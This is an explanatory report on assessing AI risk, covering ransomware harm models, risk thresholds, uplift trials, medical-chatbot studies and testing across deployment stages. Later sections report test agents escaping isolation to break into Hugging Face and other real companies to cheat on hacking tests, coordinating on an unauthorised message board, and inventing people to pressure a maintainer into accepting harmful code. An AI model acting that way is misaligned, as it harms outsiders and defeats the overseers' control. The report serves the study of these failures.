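The most detailed attempt so far is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur sending fake invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. For each, they estimated the harm without AI and then asked how AI would change it. Every scenario uses the same product:

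annual harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

In one ransomware scenario, groups of about ten experienced attackers steal data from firms with 75 to 250 employees, encrypt the original files, and demand payment. The researchers broke the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They put the chance of spreading through the victim's network at 65%, of collecting the data at 90%, of keeping control of the hacked machines at 90%, and of encrypting the files at 80%. The chance that all four of these steps succeed is 42%, and the chance that every step in the attack succeeds is 6.4%.

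The damage estimate shows how much judgement goes into each number. Surveys disagree widely about the average ransom. The researchers settled on $550,000 and assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gives an average of $165,000 per successful attack. They added $650,000 for recovery, including lost business, so the ransom itself is only about a fifth of the harm. With 10 groups making 200 attacks a year each, the total without AI comes to about $102 million a year:

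10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

They then checked whether the estimate made sense. It implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they considered plausible. Across the whole ransomware business, it implies payments of about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. Neither check proves the estimate right, but one wrong by a factor of a hundred would probably have failed both.

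Estimating the effect of AI was harder, because nobody has data connecting a test score to the number of ransomware attacks. The researchers used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each task, the experts estimated how each factor in the product would change if attackers had an AI that could solve it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After a group discussion, they answered again. This procedure is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to collect expert opinion.

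This one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, playing five different experts, for the other scenarios. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

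These are some of the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario, with the AI available in late 2025:

| | Without AI | With AI: 5th percentile | With AI: most likely | With AI: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $279,000 | $703,000 | $1.84 million |
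| Total harm a year | $102 million | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. The distribution is very lopsided. It peaks at $103 million, but a long tail of bad outcomes pulls the average well above that. The researchers found that AI increased the average harm in this scenario and in six of the other eight, so the small gap between $102 million and $103 million doesn't mean that AI makes no difference.

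In the two exceptions, the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts predicted that AI would reduce the harm by misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. They lowered several estimates only a little, but the small cuts multiplied into a large fall in the total. They also gave narrower ranges than their starting ones, which excluded the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from the method. Human experts made odd estimates too. One gave a figure that was one-third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task regardless of its difficulty.

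Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Their model leaves out any new defences companies might adopt in response and assumes that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards, both of which would tend to make it overestimate harm. On the other hand, it leaves out completely new kinds of attack and handles rare disasters poorly.

The AI in the table is also out of date. It could solve 55% of Cybench's tasks, and by December 2026 models were taking over carefully hardened networks in AISI's tests. The researchers' estimates for an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks are probably a better guide to the present. For that AI, the researchers estimated that the most likely harm was $196 million a year, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

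*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the same method for use on biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI as well, but the method has mostly been tested on cyber attacks.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold sets what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards or stop, while a risk threshold sets how much expected harm people will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how older industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable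 below one in a million. Many industries require operators whose risk falls between two such limits to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' wording on cyber attacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold but includes no number. Anthropic dropped cyber attacks from its thresholds in February 2026. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and an outsider would struggle to say which company was more careful.

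Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they limit the risk itself, which is what people care about. They can also put cyber attacks and biological weapons on one scale, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on a small danger while neglecting a large one. A company that has committed to a threshold in advance also can't decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable.

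The main argument against risk thresholds is that risk from AI is extremely hard to estimate, while capabilities are comparatively easy to test. They also give a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it could probably justify one. Regulators could reduce this problem by checking the estimates or requiring outside assessors, though that takes expertise they may not have.

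Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out where the capability thresholds belong, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They also recommend that regulators eventually set the risk thresholds, since a private company has little right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

The medication example shows how this would work if the regulator started with the allowed harm and calculated the allowed failure rate from it. Suppose each service could cause no more than 0.1 serious injuries a month. The app could then fail at most 0.05% of the time, and testers would need about 6,000 answers in a row without a failure to show that with 95% confidence. The hospital tool could fail up to 5% of the time under the same limit. Few hospitals would want a chatbot that gave dangerous advice on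 one question in twenty, so the regulator would also need to limit the risk to each patient. Other industries also set separate limits for the risk to one person and for accidents that kill many people at once.

Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to settle how much risk from AI is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. These differences reflect political choices about benefits, costs and caution, and AI's benefits are particularly hard to weigh against its harms. Many people might accept some risk from a medical chatbot if they could get no other advice.

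Developers often estimate *marginal* risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, so the result depends on which baseline they choose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use inconsistent baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can argue that its own release adds little, even as the total risk keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly because they expect their rivals to. Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

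Companies have been slow to connect the two kinds of threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for this definition because the company doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to it. Without that link, nobody outside the company can tell whether a capability threshold is set at the right level. Some laws now require developers to assess these risks, but mostly let them choose the method.

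Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from cyber attacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage, then adjusting the result for how the developer releases the model. A model that anyone can use through the company's servers has a weight of 1. A model restricted to trusted customers has a lower weight, and one that anyone can download may have a higher weight because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. Their baseline for worldwide cyber harm is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, compared with only $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024.

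At that scale, an AI that increased cyber harm by 1% would cost $5 billion a year. California's law on advanced AI counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so $5 billion spread over thousands of small thefts might never meet that threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for many of their other inputs, so their method is more useful than their results.

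### Are the estimates just guesswork?

The strongest objection to these methods is that they work poorly for harms that are very rare or have never happened. An insurer can check a flood model against a century of floods, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to check a model against. Asking experts can be almost useless, because their answers may vary so much that a company could justify nearly any decision by choosing which expert to rely on. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

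Asking AI models instead gives more consistent estimates, mostly between 3.5% and 15.8% in the same study, but there is little reason to trust them more. The models learned from much of the same text, so they may agree only because their sources are similar. Jackson and colleagues also note that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular, a problem that could get worse if models learn to recognise when their answers will affect how people treat them.

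Structured surveys collect more than one number from each expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to spread their probability across severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. The answers show whether an expert expects frequent small harms or a small chance of a disaster, which a single average would hide, but they can't show whether the expert is right.

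Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, concede much of the objection. Validating a risk model requires comparing it with real outcomes, which the model is meant to prevent. The models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so many of their results are probably best read as lower bounds. More detail can make a model worse by adding precise-looking steps that nobody knows how to estimate.

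They reply that a rough model can still be useful for some decisions. An assessor can vary each estimate and see whether the conclusion changes. If it stays the same when one number is ten times higher, it doesn't matter much that the number was a guess. Several teams can also build different models of the same threat. If the teams get different totals for the harm but find that the same safeguard would prevent the most, a company can act on that finding. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release is much more demanding, because a lower bound on the risk can't show that the risk is below the limit.

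Researchers can also test part of a chain when they can't test all of it. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI model and compare their progress on a task, such as a hacking challenge, with that of people working without it. The result can replace one of the guesses in the estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that these studies are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probably because that field has no reliable estimates of the overall risk.

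Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote a number down. An explicit estimate lets critics find the step they disagree with. In the ransomware model, someone who thinks AI will attract 500 criminal groups rather than 12 can replace that number and see how the total changes.

This reply works much better for ransomware than for extinction. Several steps in the ransomware chain have at least some data behind them, and the total could be checked against real payments. No comparable data exist for checking a single probability of human extinction. Biological weapons fall in between. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to them, they found too little evidence to support a threshold, so they listed the missing evidence instead of publishing a number.

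## How well do model tests predict harm in use?

An assessor who uses a test score in a risk model assumes that the algorithm will perform about the same for users as it did for testers. Only a few studies have checked this assumption, mostly on medical advice and laboratory biology, and several found large differences.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford made one of the most direct comparisons of chatbots' performance alone and with users. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what was probably wrong and what the patient should do. Some people used one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and a control group used any source they liked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using them did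 so in fewer than 34.5%. The chatbot users were about as good as the control group at choosing what to do, but worse at identifying what was wrong.

An assessor who relied on the models' own miss rate of about 5% would have underestimated the failure rate in use by a factor of roughly 13. Users often left out details the models needed or overlooked a correct suggestion. The participants were acting out ten scenarios, though, and people worried about their own symptoms might read more carefully. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. The study shows that the models' scores poorly predicted how much they would help, but not that the chatbots made people's choices about care worse.

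A test of the model alone doesn't measure whether people can get the right answer out of a chatbot. It will therefore tend to understate the harm from relying on medical advice, because a sick person who can't get the right answer may come to harm. It will also tend to overstate the harm from misuse, because a would-be attacker who can't get the right answer is less dangerous.

### When users can't get dangerous help

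In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether a beginner with o3 could do much of what a virologist can, as that result might suggest.

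Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no written protocols and no equipment training except in safety. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the people who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

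Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

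AI may still have helped despite this result. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. The result is still evidence against a very large effect, which a reader of the virology scores might have expected.

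Experts had expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result before it was known. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. This casts doubt on risk models that rely on expert estimates where data are missing, as the ransomware model did.

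Learning the result changed their estimates of the danger only a little. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI raised the completion rate from 5% to 25%, they would put the probability at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double their first estimate, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the disease.

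Part of the gap between the virology test and the laboratory comes from the kind of work involved. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with some of the same models. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, as Bean and colleagues also found with patients. The sample was small, and some participants had experience writing prompts, so a typical beginner might gain less.

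Nobody had to handle living cells in Zhang and colleagues' study, so one explanation for Hong and colleagues' result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by watching and doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given them wrong advice, though models from 2026 were more accurate.

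A better chatbot would make little difference to a novice's clumsiness, but developers can fix wrong advice, and to some extent they already have. The trial mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which are now about a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

Trials can also underestimate what people would manage outside them. METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. The trial also covered only novices, and a model might help a team of trained biologists in quite different ways. It cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

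### The people, tools and numbers that tests leave out

Tests of chatbot advice usually check whether an answer would be safe for an unspecified person. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, examined what happens when the grader knows who is asking. They drew up questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

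Another model, o3, graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), after considering how likely and severe any harm would be. With no client profile to consider, it rated the answers about 5, or "safe". When it graded the same answers, word for word, for highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

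An average can hide low scores among vulnerable users. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users have low vulnerability and a mean score of 5.5, 30% have medium vulnerability and a mean score of 4, and 10% have high vulnerability and a mean score of 3. The overall average is 4.8, which is close to the score from a grader who knows nothing about the users. A developer looking only at that average would see no reason to worry about the highly vulnerable users.

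Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could solve the problem by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the score given by a grader who lacked the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to share, partly because the two lists were so similar.

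o3 assigned these scores to advice for invented clients. Nobody acted on the advice, and the researchers didn't check o3's grades against those of human experts. Details about a client's debts and illness may also lower the grades whether or not the advice is worse for that client. A drop in scores is believable, since advice to fast for a day is more dangerous for some people than for others. The size of the drop is much less certain, and the models are from 2025.

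Newer models still have trouble with patients who don't know which details are important. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases that began with a vague message. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned diabetes and a missed insulin injection, which together suggest a medical emergency. All three models began with home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

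The researchers added a short instruction telling the models to ask about urgent signs first, and the number fell from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. The study used four cases and no real patients, so it can't measure how common the problem is. It shows how a model could do very well on a medical exam, where the question already contains the important facts, and still miss them in a conversation.

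A chatbot can also give a correct warning and then withdraw it. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients talked to triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, but often withdrew the warning when the patient played down the symptoms without adding new medical information. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this failure. In tests for a service in Kenya, the chatbots initially kept the warning in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After revisions, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma, a medical model, kept it in all nine.

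Tools can also make a test result out of date. The participants in the laboratory trial used general-purpose chatbots, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer mistakes when analysing genetic sequences and writing protocols. Similarly, a cheap harness was enough to close the gap between models in the Booz Allen hacking test.

Small studies also miss effects that matter at scale. If AI raised the completion rate in the laboratory trial from 5% to 6%, a group of 77 would contain less than one extra success, too few for any statistical test to detect. If 10,000 people with laboratories made the same attempt, 100 more of them would succeed. A risk assessment would have to estimate whether anywhere near that many people would try, since even a bigger trial wouldn't measure that.

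### When the format of the test changes the result

A gap between a model's results in a test and in real life may arise because the test measured the model incorrectly, rather than because of its users. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the same study found that it recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely have managed at home.

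In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the emergency figure to four cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health had rated the urgency of 33 of those 64 versions too low. In the exam-style test, the model had to pick one of four lettered answers, ranging from staying at home to going to an emergency department, and could not ask questions.

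Requiring a model to choose a lettered option could be enough to change its answer. In one asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 with letters and all 25 times in its own words, while two Claude models got every attempt right in both formats.

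When the researchers ran the 60 original cases on six models, free-text answers scored slightly lower than answers in the exam format, which suggests that exam-style tests don't simply make models look worse than they are.

| Message and form of answer | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
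| Message in a patient's words, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

All the free-text answers in the 50% told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "now". Many free-text answers also told patients to go to hospital if a further check turned out badly. The safety of such an answer depends on whether the patient does the check, which a single-message test can't measure.

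The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues make it hard to put the 51.6%, or any single figure from such a test, directly into a risk model. An assessor would need to know how much the figure changes when testers change the wording and the form of the answer. Separately, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that it is safe.

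### Does safety belong to the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think many of these tests start from a mistaken assumption. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the website, which isn't part of the model's input, so the model cannot distinguish this request from a legitimate one. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked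 sites. They would still have experts attack models before release, to get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

They make a similar argument about biological weapons, writing that the information is already online and the hard parts are getting materials and doing the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' main result fits this well, since people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. But Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis weakens the case. If the models' mistakes were part of what held the novices back, then the danger depended partly on a property of the models, their accuracy.

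The best evidence that context matters comes from studies of advice. Kempermann and colleagues found that the safety score of identical advice depended on who received it, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well its users would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that context matters therefore seems to hold for advice too, although they didn't press it there and accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on flawed medical or legal advice.

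O'Keefe (2024), a legal researcher, replied that AI safety is *sometimes* a model property, meaning that changing the model is sometimes the sensible way to make AI safer. In other cases it makes more sense to change the system around the model or the setting in which people use it. O'Keefe objects to any general rule that excludes one of these options.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether testers can judge safety from the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether developers can improve safety by changing the model, and the answers can differ. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users supports O'Keefe's view, because it made the model worse for a great many users at once and withdrawing it was the obvious remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some exceptions to their own view, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

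The way expected harm is calculated helps to reconcile the two views. Halving a model's failure rate halves the harm if everything else stays the same, but the failure rate alone is not enough to calculate the harm. Other factors may also change, for example if people stop checking a chatbot that is usually right.

The Oxford study shows that a better model may achieve little when the main problem is elsewhere. Going from 94.9% to a perfect score would have added about five percentage points to the models' own score, while at least 60 points were lost when people used the models. Improving how the chatbots asked questions would probably have helped more. Hua and colleagues' instruction is a fix of this kind and required no change to the models, but they didn't test whether it led patients to better decisions.

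### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that two safety traditions developed separately and could help each other. They use "upstream" for the work that developers of general-purpose models do before anyone has chosen a particular use, which is largely testing what a model can do and attacking its safeguards. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of analysing a product in the place where people will use it.

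A downstream engineer starts with a hazard, such as a medical pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and traces it back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. The setting matters from the beginning. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it must limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it.

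Standards for a good result also differ greatly between the two traditions. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while upstream testers report success rates in the tens of percent for attacks on safeguards. McDermid and colleagues observe that these rates look far from acceptable, but that whether they are acceptable depends on the use, which upstream tests mostly leave out.

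One proposal is for upstream testers to describe the general ways a model goes wrong, so that downstream engineers can work out what each would mean in a particular setting. For example, models do worse when conditions differ from their training data. If a driverless car trained in France were to be used in Germany, an engineer would ask whether German road signs differ in size or meaning, and whether the difference could send the car the wrong way. Engineers already have a method for this kind of questioning, called HAZOP, in which they go through a system with prompts such as "omission" (something doesn't happen when it should) and "commission" (something happens when it shouldn't).

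The medical studies suggest that this could work. An engineer using "omission" would ask what happens if a chatbot doesn't ask about diabetes, and using "commission" would ask what happens if it gives home-care advice too early. Hua and colleagues found both failures. Upstream testers already measure whether models give in to users who push back. In a triage service, a model that gives in could withdraw a warning about meningitis, which is a hazard an engineer can assess and design against.

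McDermid and colleagues describe parts of the idea as speculative, and they haven't tried it on a real product. It works best when a company builds a specific product on top of a general model, because someone is then responsible for the downstream analysis. They recognise that people also use general-purpose models directly, but offer much less for that case. When someone types symptoms into an ordinary chatbot, no hospital or medical software company is involved. Only the developer can study that use in any detail, and it would have to cover medicine, money, law and everything else people ask about.

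## What can be assessed before deployment, and what only afterwards?

Both safety and risk have to be assessed before and after release. A company has to forecast the risk before release because the decision to release depends on it, but nobody can observe real patients using a chatbot until it is available to them. Safety testing has to continue for as long as people use the model, because a result goes out of date when the developer updates the model, someone connects it to a new tool, or attackers find a new way past its safeguards.

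How much the assessor has to assume changes from one stage to the next. The table follows a model that stays on its developer's servers.

| Stage | What a safety assessment can test | What a risk assessment can know | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unfinished versions of the model | How earlier models behaved, and the plans for release | That the model can't reach anyone outside |
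| Internal testing and use | The finished model, with and without safeguards | Which staff use it, and what it can access | That the barriers around it hold |
| Limited release | The whole system, with its real filters and tools | What a small group of users does with it | That other people will use it in similar ways |
| General release | The system against attacks that outsiders invent | Actual uses, complaints and incidents | How much harm nobody reports |
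| Update | The new version against the old one | How people used the old version | That they will use the new one in the same way |

### During training

Shevlane and colleagues recommend starting assessment before the training run. Developers can test weaker models, forecast how the planned model will perform, and then test it at regular intervals as it trains. If the results are worrying, they can pause the run, change the training methods or train a smaller model. A good result applies only to the version tested, since the model may gain new abilities as training continues.

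Running the most expensive tests at every interval would be impractical. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest starting with cheap tests that a dangerous model ought to pass easily. In one, HonestCyberEval, testers show the model the lines of code that contain a security flaw. If the model tries to exploit the flaw and fails even with this help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack. A model that succeeds may still be incapable of a real attack, because a real attacker would also have to find the flaw, so the testers would move on to a harder and more expensive test.

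Before deployment, a risk assessor has no users to study but can use early indicators. Mougan and colleagues list several, including the training data, the systems the developer plans to connect the model to, and the number of potential users. A company that plans to put a model in an app with hundreds of millions of users already knows a lot about the model's reach, even if it doesn't yet know the error rate.

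Developers can no longer assume that a model in training can't harm outsiders, an assumption that failed at OpenAI in 2026. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent (a copy of a model working through a task on its own) accessed the internet on 26 May, although OpenAI hadn't enabled internet access for many of the training environments. One team noticed this kind of activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't grasp its significance, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests a few days later.

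### When the safety test is the source of the harm

Those tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as is usual in capability tests.

The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

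The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the people most exposed were outsiders who had never used it and didn't know it existed. If OpenAI had assessed risk only before releases, it would never have assessed this model. An assessment of the public product could also have been misleadingly reassuring, because OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software.

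OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The testers had said that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company running the test environment, knew that a configuration mistake had left a connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

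Few pre-release tests would be large enough to detect a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Many of those 141,006 runs may not have had a working internet connection, so the rate among those that did was presumably higher.

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests by Irregular. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed a configuration mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Again, a fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model had internet access that the testers hadn't intended. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

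The British case was different because the AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the models internet access, which a human attacker would also have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

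Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of the model's 43 runs. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of the model's usual behaviour, partly because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", so the risk assessment was out of date before the safety assessment began.

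Testers get better measurements from capability tests when they make the conditions realistic and switch off the safeguards, but these incidents show that both choices also make an accident more harmful. A test of a powerful model therefore needs its own risk assessment, which should cover what the model could reach if a barrier failed and how quickly someone would notice. AISI's staff stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

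### What a limited release can reveal

Releasing a model to a few users gives developers their first evidence about real use while they can still limit the damage. How much they learn depends on who those users are. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, because it was so capable at hacking. These organisations' experience could show how well the model works for a company's own security staff, but it would provide little evidence about what criminals might do with it, which was the risk that led Anthropic to limit the release.

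A small group will also usually miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 50,000 each week, and the developer gives it to 5,000 people for a week. There is only about a 10% chance that even one of them will be seriously harmed. If the developer then releases it to 500 million people, it will harm about 10,000 of them in the first week.

Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates. This works best when harm appears quickly and users notice it. A longer trial may not help if the developer is measuring the wrong thing, as OpenAI was with ChatGPT in April 2025.

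### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

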